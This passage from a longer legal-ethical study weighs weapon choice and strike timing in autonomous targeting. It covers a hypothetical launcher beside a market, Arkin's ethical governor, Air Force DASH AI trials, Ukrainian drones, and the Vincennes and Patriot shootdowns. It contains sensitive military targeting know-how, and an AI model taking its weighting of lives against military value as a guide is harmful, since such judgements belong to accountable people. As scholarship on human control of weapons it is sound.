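The small munition's chance of success is 0.1 higher than jamming's, but it causes one more death, so it scores higher only if 0.1V is more than 1. The bomb still scores higher than the small munition only if V is more than 25. Jamming is therefore best when V is below 10, the small munition when V is between 10 and 25, and the bomb when V is above 25.

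Small errors in the estimates can greatly change these ranges. If the small munition would kill two people instead of one, it is never the best choice. Jamming scores highest when V is below 20, the bomb scores highest when V is above 20, and all three methods score 12 when V is exactly 20. The purpose of the attack matters just as much. For the month-long campaign against the enemy's air defences, a night of jamming might be worth only half as much as destroying the launcher. Jamming would then score 0.3V, and the small munition would score higher once V exceeded just 2.5.

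The method with the highest score may not satisfy the legal duty to take precautions. At a V of 30, the bomb scores 21 and the small munition 20, but the bomb kills five more people. A lawyer could well conclude that the small munition was a feasible way to reduce the harm and that the commander had to use it.

V is the human judgement hidden in the program. If someone raises it from 20 to 30, the recommendation changes from the small munition to the bomb, and expected deaths rise from one to six, although nothing at the market has changed. The commander might set V, but so might an analyst filling in a priority list weeks earlier or a programmer choosing a default. A more transparent display would show the officer the thresholds as well as the recommendation. The officer would then know that choosing the bomb means treating the launcher as worth more than 25 civilian deaths.

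### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed a program that both searches for a method of attack and checks whether the attack is permissible. Arkin called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The program sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires the weapon. The US Army funded the work, and by 2009 the group had a prototype running in simulation.

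1. People authorise lethal force, accept responsibility for the mission and set the military necessity of the target on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The program turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". If the robot is not certain enough of what the target is, it may move to get a better view.
3. The program compares these statements with prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
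4. It then looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would cause the least harm. If that harm is still too great for the target's level of necessity, it tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not attack.

The fourth step is a useful safeguard against a machine that attacks everything the law allows. According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the governor checks for a "human-generated obligation". But a person can create that obligation for a whole category of targets. An order to engage every convoy, for example, would create it even for convoys that nobody has seen yet.

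In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as protected cultural property. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital and a crowded apartment building, with a taxi nearby. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

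Whether that was acceptable depended on the necessity level. In the prototype, level 1 permits no harm to civilians, level 2 low harm, levels 3 and 4 medium harm, and level 5 high harm. People have to give the governor this level. Arkin's group did so for the tests, and in a real mission whoever assigned priorities to the targets would have to. If that person entered a 1, the people in the taxi would be safe. The governor can apply a judgement of military necessity consistently, but it cannot detect when that judgement is wrong or out of date.

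The fifth step is also flawed because the search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that passes, whereas the duty to minimise harm requires comparing it with less harmful alternatives. At the market, the search would start with the bomb. If the necessity level allowed six civilian deaths, the governor would approve the bomb without examining the small munition, which would cause only one.

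A programmer could make the governor test every weapon before choosing one. But the governor would then need something like V to determine how much extra harm a higher chance of success justifies, because a scale of tolerable harm does not contain that information.

### The DASH trials

More recent software proposes complete plans for people to choose from. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested such tools in Las Vegas, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies spend about two weeks writing software alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then work through simulated problems with and without the software.

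The second trial, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) lists some of what battle managers consider in making these matches, including the details of the target, the friendly forces available, the weather and the risk to civilians. The tools gave them a ranked list of options, often with reasons. One sergeant found the lists helpful because they included space and naval systems that would not otherwise have come to mind. This is a benefit under Article 57 because an attacker has to think of a less harmful method before choosing it.

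According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the AI tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

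Officials have given inconsistent figures for the improvement. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the trials, said the software produced ten options in eight seconds, compared with three in 16 minutes. That makes it 120 times faster, with about three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many options. Both accounts describe a large gain in speed, but its exact size is uncertain. The two men may have been describing different tools or runs.

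Major General Claude also said that not all of the options were viable, giving the example of a plan that used an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. At the market, an error like that could put the small munition at the top of the list on a night when it had almost no chance of finding the launcher. A tired officer approving the twentieth plan of the shift might miss the error, though an experienced weaponeer would notice it immediately.

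The tools can generate more options than an officer may have time to review. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to get through one problem, by which time the launcher might have left. Officers will look at only the top few, so the ranking will largely determine which one they choose. Ohlund said that the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Somebody must have translated that intent into a form the software could use, and that translation serves the same function as V.

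The third trial, later in 2025, tested plans for whole operations, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account of the trial, Henley reports that the software needed less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people. The best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the people's plans. This comparison favours the software because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. Even so, trained operators produced unusable plans about half the time, so their performance is a poor standard for judging the software.

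The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs. But they introduced the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the trial only partly tested whether the tools had overcome the earlier trouble with cloud. "Viable and tactically valid" is also mainly a military standard, so a plan could meet it and still cause five civilian deaths that another plan would have avoided.

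In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool, which identified possible targets, matched weapons to them and produced plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), a captain says that a team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one. Connecting tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only 73 per cent of the time, unless a person or a later tool caught the mistakes.

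A trial in July 2026 came closer to testing the difficult part of choosing a method. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the fight and some problems had no perfect answer. Henley gives no figures for speed or errors in that trial. Such figures would be more informative than the earlier ones, because a tool that is excellent at checking fuel and range may still be poor at weighing a mission's success against civilian lives.

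All the tools in these trials were decision-support systems, and the officers in charge say that people will always make the final decision. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes two ways to arrange this. A person "in the loop" helps to create the decision, while a person "on the loop" makes "some final decisions" after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. Under the second arrangement, an officer could approve the small munition without learning that jamming was fourth on the list.

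### Must a robot kill?

The software in these trials chooses among methods designed for human forces. A robot has no life to protect, so it might make different methods possible. *The Problem with Killer Robots* (Wood, 2020) argues that this advantage undermines the case for making autonomous weapons lethal. Wood grants supporters' claims that the robots will aim better than soldiers, think faster and take risks that no commander could ask of a person. But he argues that a robot with those abilities could usually put an enemy soldier out of action without killing him, for example by shooting him in the leg, and that killing him is unnecessary if it achieves nothing more.

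Wood bases the legal part of this argument on the rules about weapons, which avoids the dispute about whether soldiers must use the least harmful means against enemy fighters. Article 35 of the Protocol bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and Article 36 requires states to review weapons. Wood infers that before a state fields a lethal autonomous weapon, it must show that lethality brings a real military advantage. He also thinks it must show that the robot, rather than a person, needs to make the decision to kill. Otherwise the robot could act alone in attacks meant only to disable, and need a person's permission for attacks expected to kill.

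Wood considers the objection that robots should use the minimum force necessary, which would sometimes be lethal. He agrees that this is easier to defend in theory. But to work out the minimum, a robot would have to weigh harms against benefits with incomplete information, and he thinks robots can't make such moral and legal judgements. A fixed rule against lethal force is much easier to program. Wood was writing before current AI, which can produce reasoned comparisons like this in seconds. His doubt now applies more to whether anyone should rely on the comparison than to whether a machine can make it.

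Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo defend the requirement that Wood considers impractical. In *Jus in Bello Necessity, The Requirement of Minimal Force, and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), they argue that the principle of necessity in just war theory includes a requirement of minimal force. They contend that writers on autonomous weapons have largely overlooked this requirement and have therefore neglected what combatants owe to each other. On this view, protecting civilians is not enough to justify a method, because enemy soldiers also have a claim to be spared needless harm.

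That claim could change the choice at the market. Suppose three people are in the launcher and would die if the strike succeeded, and the commander gives each of their lives a third of the weight of a civilian's. This adds 0.7 × 3 × ⅓ = 0.7 to the harm counted against the small munition, raising it from 1 unit to 1.7, while jamming's score stays the same. Jamming therefore remains the best method until V reaches 17, whereas a commander who gives the crew's lives no weight would switch to the munition at 10. The theory of minimal force does not determine the fraction, but it rules out leaving the crew out of the comparison without thinking about it.

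Wood's legal argument is weaker than the moral one. The ban on superfluous injury has mainly applied to the effects of particular weapons, such as exploding or expanding bullets. A robot that fires ordinary rifle bullets uses lawful ammunition even if it aims at the chest. The ICRC and some states consider "lethal" a misleading label for autonomous weapons because lethality depends on how people use a weapon, not on its design. Article 36 also requires a state to determine whether a weapon is lawful, which is not obviously the same as proving that killing is militarily useful.

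Aiming for the leg also has practical difficulties. A leg is a smaller target than a chest, a leg wound can be fatal, and a wounded soldier may still be able to launch a missile. Wood accepts that some wounded soldiers will die and that others will go on fighting. He also concedes that necessity does not rule out lethal weapons if they are more effective. His argument therefore depends on whether they are, and nobody has yet made that comparison in combat.

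Another objection is that many autonomous weapons carry explosives, and nobody can fire a Hellfire missile non-lethally. Wood answers that the weapon can prompt a person for permission first. To avoid delay, he would let that person give the robot blanket permission to use whatever force it determines is appropriate. This concession considerably weakens his answer. An officer who grants blanket permission before a fight has done much the same as one who activates a lethal weapon, and no person will decide whether any particular death is necessary.

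A weapon that does not kill can still do serious harm. *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, an article about how police might use such weapons, criticises the debate for treating death as the standard form of harm and neglecting others, such as the loss of freedom from domination. In war, an army that could disable people cheaply and without risk might do so far more often. A policy of shooting soldiers in the knee would leave many of them disabled for life.

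Wood's idea is more useful at the market if it applies to the vehicle. Suppose a small drone could fly in low, check that nobody was near and place a charge on the launcher's firing mechanism. The crew would probably shoot down some of these drones, a risk no pilot could reasonably accept, so the option is possible only without a pilot on board. Suppose the method has a 0.65 chance of success and no expected deaths. The drone then scores higher than jamming at every value of V. The small munition would score higher than the drone only when 0.05V was more than 1, which means a V above 20, compared with 10 for jamming. A commander who has the drone can therefore no longer justify the munition by this score when V is between 10 and 20.

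### When the autonomous weapon becomes obligatory

Wood's later article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the law can require an attacker to use an autonomous weapon that kills people, a conclusion that at first seems to contradict his earlier one. In its example of the enemy command centre in a city, the armed drone would kill fewer civilians than the guided bomb. Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone, because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires the less harmful of two feasible means.

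The two conclusions are compatible because they compare the lethal drone with different alternatives. It saves several civilians compared with the bomb, but would look needlessly destructive, at least on Wood's earlier argument, compared with a drone that could disable the same soldiers without killing them. The non-lethal drone would also make mistakes less harmful, since a cleaner with a mop who was shot in the leg would have a better chance of surviving. But the attacker in the example does not have such a drone, and the duty to take feasible precautions covers only available methods.

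The obligation also depends on the estimates being right. Wood places an office building with a few dozen workers next to the command centre. If the bomb would kill eight civilians and the drone four, a one-in-ten chance that the drone would also stray into the office building and kill 40 people would add four expected deaths and cancel the drone's advantage. Wood deals with this risk by assuming that the attacker confines the drone tightly to the target building. A commander would need good evidence that the confinement worked before treating the drone as the safer weapon.

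This reasoning does not favour autonomous weapons in themselves. If a soldier or a remotely piloted drone could feasibly do the same job with two civilian deaths, the attacker would have to use that method instead. In the market attack, the same duty means that an officer with a small munition ready to launch cannot choose the bomb merely because the software ranked it first.

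## Deciding when to attack

An officer who has chosen a weapon to use against the launcher still has to decide when to attack. It is noon on Thursday, the market is full, and the stalls close at two. A strike after closing time would endanger far fewer people, but the launcher may have moved by then.

Timing also changes the military advantage. If the attacker strikes at noon, the enemy has all afternoon to bring up another launcher before the transport aircraft fly past that night. A strike ten minutes before the flight would leave the enemy no time to replace the launcher, but the attacker could not try again after a miss.

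### Strike now or wait for the market to close

Suppose that after the market closes, expected deaths fall from 6 to 1 for the bomb and from 1 to 0.1 for the small munition, while their chances of success stay at 0.9 and 0.7. There is a 30 per cent chance that the launcher leaves before two o'clock, in which case the attacker gains nothing and harms nobody. The score for waiting is therefore 0.7 times the score for a strike if the launcher stays.

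| Weapon | Score at noon | Score for waiting | Noon is better if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 0.9V − 6 | 0.63V − 0.7 | about 19.6 |
| Small munition | 0.7V − 1 | 0.49V − 0.07 | about 4.4 |

Waiting with the bomb reduces the expected benefit by 0.27V and expected deaths by 5.3, so waiting is better if V is below 5.3 ÷ 0.27, or about 19.6. Waiting with the small munition reduces the expected benefit by 0.21V and expected deaths by 0.93, so waiting is better only if V is below about 4.4. If V is 10, a planner who assumes the bomb will be used would be right to advise waiting, but that advice would be wrong for an officer with the small munition.

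Comparing two times for a single weapon can also mislead. At a V of 22, using the small munition at noon scores 14.4, which is better than bombing at noon (13.8) or after closing time (13.2). An officer who compared only the two bombing times would seem to have a reason to bomb at once.

Waiting is also a precaution, so the score does not settle the legal question. At a V of 5, the small munition scores 2.5 at noon and 2.4 if the officer waits, but waiting reduces the expected deaths from 1 to 0.07. A lawyer could reasonably tell the officer that waiting was feasible and therefore legally required.

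The result depends heavily on the estimated chance that the launcher will leave, which may be the least reliable number in the calculation. If that chance is 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 13 for the small munition and about 57 for the bomb. If it is 60 per cent, the thresholds fall to about 2.3 and 10.4. An analyst may have good grounds for an estimate after watching this crew for a week, but not from a single photograph.

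The calculation also assumes that V stays the same. Suppose the launcher's loss is worth 10 after two o'clock but only 8 at noon, because an earlier strike gives the enemy longer to send a replacement. With the small munition, striking at noon then scores 4.6 and waiting scores 4.8, so the officer should wait, even though both values of V are well above 4.4.

### The gap between activation and strike

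Delegating the timing of an attack means choosing a period in which it may happen and accepting a strike at any moment within it. An officer who sends up a loitering munition with two hours of fuel to search for launchers knows only that any strike will come within those two hours. The munition will attack when it finds a launcher, even if the officer would have preferred another time. When firing at a launcher already visible on a screen, the officer knows when the strike will happen, give or take the munition's flight time.

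The window in which a weapon can attack may be long. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that flies to a set area, listens for the signals of known air-defence radars and dives on one it detects. Its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is, and according to one account that Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours. A sea mine can wait much longer. The American CAPTOR, which CNAS dates to 1979, was designed to sit on the deep ocean floor until it heard a Soviet submarine, then release a torpedo. The long wait added little danger because CAPTOR ignored surface ships, friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were, and there was little else for it to hit.

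The length of the gap matters less than how much can change during it. The launcher stays a military objective wherever it goes, but a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross may be an ordinary civilian bridge again an hour later. People change status fastest, and the ICRC points out that a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded.

A moving target's location also becomes more uncertain quickly. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to the estimated position of an enemy ship and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed since the launch. A launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last sighting after half an hour, and within 40 kilometres after an hour. Doubling the time quadruples the search area, which then contains more places where civilians gather,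 such as markets.

The same effect can be put in terms of the officer's judgement. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in every ten minutes of a material change, meaning one that would have altered the decision to attack, such as a crowd gathering or headquarters cancelling the flight. If these chances are independent, the probability that the officer's assessment is out of date after n periods of ten minutes is

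1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Time since activation | Chance that the assessment is out of date |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% |
| 40 minutes | 18.5% |
| 2 hours | 46% |
| 4 hours | 71% |

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real changes do not arrive at a steady rate. Some follow a timetable, like the opening of a market, and an officer can plan around them. The formula describes unscheduled changes. It also shows that if someone checks the latest information every 40 minutes and can update or stop the weapon, the chance of acting on an old assessment never rises above 18.5 per cent, however long the munition stays in the air.

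The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, as CNAS quotes it, addresses this problem by requiring weapons to finish an engagement within a time that fits the intentions of the commander and the operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or seek an operator's input before continuing. The rule still requires the commander to have a time in mind, and a commander could easily let the engagement last until the weapon runs out of fuel.

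### When an attack begins

Most targeting rules apply to "attacks", so an officer's duties depend partly on when an attack starts. The exact start hardly matters when an aircraft drops a bomb, because the decision, release and explosion all happen within about a minute. But if a munition circles for two hours, a lawyer could say the attack starts when the munition is activated, when it reaches the search area, when its software recognises its target or when it dives.

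The ICRC places the decision to attack at activation. It reasons that the law requires people to assess an attack, and that with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation, since nobody intervenes afterwards. It also points to the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks to the laying of a mine. The ICRC therefore wants people to judge every possible strike in advance.

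The ICRC's first reason is partly circular because it assumes that people must make every legal assessment themselves, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with mines is stronger because it relies on a rule that states have accepted.

Boulanin and colleagues examine two tests for when an attack starts. Under the first, it starts with the act that sets it in motion, which for an autonomous weapon would usually be activation. They note a possible exception for a weapon that is activated at a distant base and starts searching only on arrival. Under the second test, an attack starts when a person or object is directly endangered. This test is less definite. If a munition is searching for a launcher and there are shoppers beside it, they might be in danger as soon as the search begins, or only once the munition has singled out the launcher.

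In a 2019 paper that Boulanin and colleagues quote, the United States stated that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that "mere activation" might not be an attack at all. On this view, an officer need not treat every launch as a completed decision to use force. But if the attack begins only when the munition selects its target, no person may be making a decision at that moment, and anyone who takes this view must explain who carries out the duties that come with an attack.

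Sari breaks the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the kind of thing described is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object about to be struck is the one the information is about. For a Harpy, people do the third task before launch, when they decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load the radars' signals into its library. The Harpy does the fourth task and part of the first two in flight.

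In Sari's view, nobody can complete the duty to verify targets when the weapon is activated, because there is no particular target yet. Nor can anyone complete the proportionality assessment then, since the expected harm depends on where the target is and who is near it. An attacker could send the sensor data back to a person, let the weapon judge proportionality, or program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Sari considers the first option slow and the second beyond current systems, and thinks the third would severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

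Sari then argues that the ICRC's position is inconsistent. If only people may make the legal assessments, and they cannot finish them before the weapon has found a target, then every autonomous weapon is illegal. The ICRC does not believe they all are, so in Sari's view it should give up the claim that no legal assessment may be delegated to a machine.

The ICRC can reasonably reply that an officer can sometimes judge every member of a group without knowing which one the weapon will attack, as with launchers in empty desert. As Sari acknowledges, the duty to verify requires doing everything feasible, so it does not demand certainty. This reply works for the desert but not for the market, where strikes on two identical launchers could cause very different amounts of harm. The ICRC would not allow the weapon there anyway, since it wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

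The two sides are also closer on what happens after activation than their dispute suggests, since both reject the idea that an officer who activates the weapon has no further duties. The ICRC maintains that those responsible must keep collecting and analysing information during an attack as far as feasible, and that advance instructions alone are not enough.

A related question is how much activity counts as one attack. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) for grouping strikes that are close together in time and space. He rejects treating every shot as an attack that a person must assess separately, because the law would then rule out autonomous weapons entirely. He also rejects treating everything after one activation as a single attack, because that would permit almost unlimited activity on the basis of one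 assessment.

*Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (Asser Institute, 2024) gives an example in which different ways of counting attacks produce very different totals. At noon a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander sends it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting shots gives 13 attacks, counting tanks gives 8, and counting activations gives 2. Kwik's method gives 5, presumably because the platoon counts as one group and the tanks on separate roads count individually. The number of attacks determines how often the commander must verify the target again and consider whether to stop. At the very least, it seems right that the commander should have to reassess after the pause between noon and three.

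### Cancelling an attack in practice

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies when "it becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. This can become apparent only if a person or device can detect it. States disagree about what this duty requires for autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states infer a duty to supervise the weapon and keep the ability to stop it. Others object that this would make many ordinary missiles unlawful, because nobody can recall them after launch, and they read the duty as covering only what is feasible at the time.

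CNAS gives a practical reason for the narrower reading. The CBU-105's 40 charges strike within seconds of release, and supervising them individually would take 40 operators. A general requirement for supervision might also lead commanders to use unguided weapons, which miss more often and which nobody can stop either.

According to the ICRC, however, an attacker cannot choose a weapon that is too fast to stop and then argue that stopping it was not feasible. If another available weapon would have let a person intervene to prevent civilian harm, the attacker may have to use that one. The CBU-105 may therefore be acceptable against a column of tanks in open country, but a commander using it at the market would have to explain why a munition with a data link would not have worked.

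Even with a link, the operator needs enough time to cancel the attack. Suppose the small munition recognises the launcher 40 seconds before impact. The operator needs 15 seconds to receive and understand the picture, 20 to decide and 5 to send the order to break off. Those steps take all 40 seconds, so the order would come too late. If the munition circled for two more minutes before diving, the operator would have a real chance to cancel.

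That delay would reduce the attack's expected benefit only slightly in this case. If the 30 per cent chance of the launcher leaving is spread evenly over two hours, the chance that it leaves in any given two minutes is about 0.6 per cent. At a V of 10, the attacker gives up about 0.04 units of expected benefit (0.006 × 0.7 × 10). On this arithmetic, the pause is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death in every 25 attacks. Someone who claims that there is no time for a person to check a target should be able to show a similar calculation that favours attacking without the check.

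Some weapons cancel their own attacks. The Harpy breaks off if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting before impact. This may prevent some mistakes, but the reason for breaking off is technical rather than legal, since a radar that has just been switched off is still a lawful target. The Harpy would not break off if a bus stopped beside a radar that was still transmitting. An automatic abort protects civilians only if its designers made it respond to something that affects civilian safety and gave the weapon a sensor that can detect it.

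The June 2026 draft text from the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons calls for human judgement and control but does not require constant direct control. Sari finds that the draft gives little guidance on which tasks a person must keep. The Geneva Academy recommends limiting each attack in time and space so that people can recognise changes and adjust soon enough. For the launcher, this would mean comparing the operator's 40 seconds with how quickly the market can fill up.

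### When a machine should choose the moment

Missile defence is the clearest case for letting a machine decide when to fire. A sea-skimming missile that appears 20 kilometres away and travels at 300 metres a second will arrive in about 67 seconds, or 22 seconds at three times that speed. The defending ship may need to fire several times in that interval, so a two-minute delay, which would matter very little at the market, would lose the ship.

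*Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* (Kleczkowska, 2023) argues that the decision to switch on an autonomous weapon system carries particular responsibility, because people cannot correct the system quickly enough if it fails. People then control the timing of attacks by deciding when the automatic mode should be on. A captain can use it while missiles are likely and the sky is clear of friendly aircraft, and turn it off when either condition changes. This works only if someone is watching for the change, which is dull work after many quiet days on patrol.

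Jamming is another reason to delegate the decision of when to attack. If the enemy cuts the link to a drone, the drone can return, crash or continue on its own. A force that always requires a person to confirm the strike gives the enemy an easy way to stop it. But the ability to continue matters most just before impact, after a person has chosen the target. Jamming is a much weaker reason for letting the weapon look for new targets after losing contact.

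Machines can also wait without fear. A pilot circling over enemy air defences has good reason to attack and leave, and a frightened soldier may fire early. The benefit of patience can be estimated. Suppose a munition watches the launcher until two o'clock and strikes it after the market closes, but attacks earlier if the launcher starts to leave. A strike on the departing launcher has a 0.5 chance of success and causes 0.5 expected deaths. The score for watching is

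0.7 × (0.7V − 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.5V − 0.5) = 0.64V − 0.22.

Striking at noon with the small munition scores 0.7V − 1, which is higher than the score for waiting only if V is more than 13. Without the ability to watch and follow, the threshold was 4.4, so having that ability makes waiting the better choice over a much wider range of V.

However, most of this benefit comes from having no crew at risk. A remotely piloted drone can also delay an attack without endangering a crew, and its operators can change shift every few hours. The argument therefore supports full autonomy only where the communications link is unreliable or the force has too few operators. An autonomous munition must also be programmed to wait, because one that attacks the first match it finds will attack sooner than a pilot would.

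### Drones that finish attacks alone in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links of small attack drones, and hills and buildings cut the signal when a drone descends. Engineers responded with software that lets the pilot lock on to a target he or she finds on the screen. The drone then steers itself for the last few hundred metres, even if the picture disappears.

In a March 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. She concluded that the drones did not yet fight fully autonomously. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, so the technique had moved well beyond trials. A higher hit rate means that each target takes fewer drones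 and fewer crash in the wrong place, but it does not measure how often the pilot chose the right target.

Ukraine's security service described a different arrangement after its attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. It said that people controlled the drones with help from AI, and that some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route. Their warheads then detonated automatically when they reached the designated targets. People had chosen the aircraft beforehand, so they left little of the decision about whether to attack to the software. The bombers were also parked on military airfields, so there was little need to reconsider the risk to civilians.

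The clearest claim that a drone finds its own targets concerns the Russian V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets using AI, and that Russian forces were using it in the Sumy region. The service examined captured hardware, including a small Nvidia computer, but Ukraine is a party to the war. The computer can run such software, but that does not show how often the drone selected targets without a person or how often it chose correctly.

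These drones differ greatly in how long they act alone. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second reaches its target in 25 seconds. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a material change every ten minutes, the pilot's assessment has about a 0.2 per cent chance of going out of date in that time. After an hour of independent searching, the chance would be about 26 per cent. The June 2026 draft in the weapons talks makes a similar division. According to Sari, it does not treat a system as autonomous if the people carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Most of the documented Ukrainian drones would therefore not count as autonomous, but the V2U would if the description of it is right.

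Both sides also fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them. Radio interference cannot affect the cable, so these drones resist jamming without giving up human control. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but it lets a person keep watching until impact. An army that uses cable-guided drones for one task therefore cannot easily claim that the same task requires autonomy.

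### When a person should choose the moment

The best argument for leaving timing to people is that the reasons for an attack can change because of events the weapon cannot detect. If a ceasefire takes effect at six o'clock, a munition launched at five with four hours of fuel may still strike at ten past six.

The wider operation may also end early. The ICRC accepts that when loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger air attack, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to that attack, but it adds that the larger attack must be a finite event with defined limits. If the bombers turn back at midnight, destroying a radar at one no longer helps them. The strike might still weaken the enemy's defences for later raids, but that is a different advantage, which the commander did not weigh against the expected harm to people living nearby.

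The timing of an attack is a political matter because attacking can escalate a conflict. Suppose two states have massed troops along a border but are not yet fighting. One side's automatic system detects a launcher raising its missiles and fires first. Whether this is legal depends on whether an attack was about to happen, and a raised missile could also mean a drill or a bluff. Kleczkowska finds no legal reason to exclude autonomous weapons from self-defence in general. But she argues that states should not use them for anticipatory strikes, because the law on such strikes is vague and the weapons can behave unpredictably. The defender may lose some launchers during a short delay, but the delay gives governments a chance to find out whether they are at war.

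This reasoning applies less to intercepting a missile already in flight. Shooting it down kills nobody on the other side and leaves more room for diplomacy than letting it hit a ship. A state might therefore sensibly let a machine decide when to intercept missiles but require a minister to decide when to attack the launchers that fired them.

### Vincennes and Patriot

In two well-documented failures, people and automated systems made decisions under time pressure. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis air-defence system, so people at first suspected the computers.

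According to the Pentagon's account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. Over the next 3 minutes and 45 seconds, while one team in the command centre worked frantically on the gunboat battle, the crew had to identify the approaching aircraft, and they mistook it for an F-14 fighter.

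According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that sailors misread the radar data and gave faulty information to the captain, Will Rogers, who ordered two missiles launched. Aegis had measured the flight correctly. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards them.

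The design still made the crew's mistake easier to make. The large displays in the command centre did not show altitude, so the crew had to read the figures on a small screen and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing. CNAS attributes the disaster to overloaded commanders and suggests that better automatic data processing might have prevented it. That is plausible, but it supports only software that clearly shows whether an aircraft is climbing, not software that decides when to fire.

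The burden of proof also mattered. Rogers was looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless, so it seemed more dangerous the longer it stayed silent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* also reports that one officer was faulted for not verifying the information he passed on. A machine that followed the same rule and received the same wrong report would also have fired, probably sooner.

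The errors were divided differently in the 2003 Iraq war, when American ground-based Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members.

This time the first error was in the system. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria in its software were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment was also not working, so the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic query. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their training had taught them to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms, and they lacked the communications equipment that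 would have shown them the wider air picture. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system again reported a missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the crew had kept the system in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until a person made them ready. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot, but in automatic mode the system fired as soon as they became available. The officer had made the decision to fire without knowing it.

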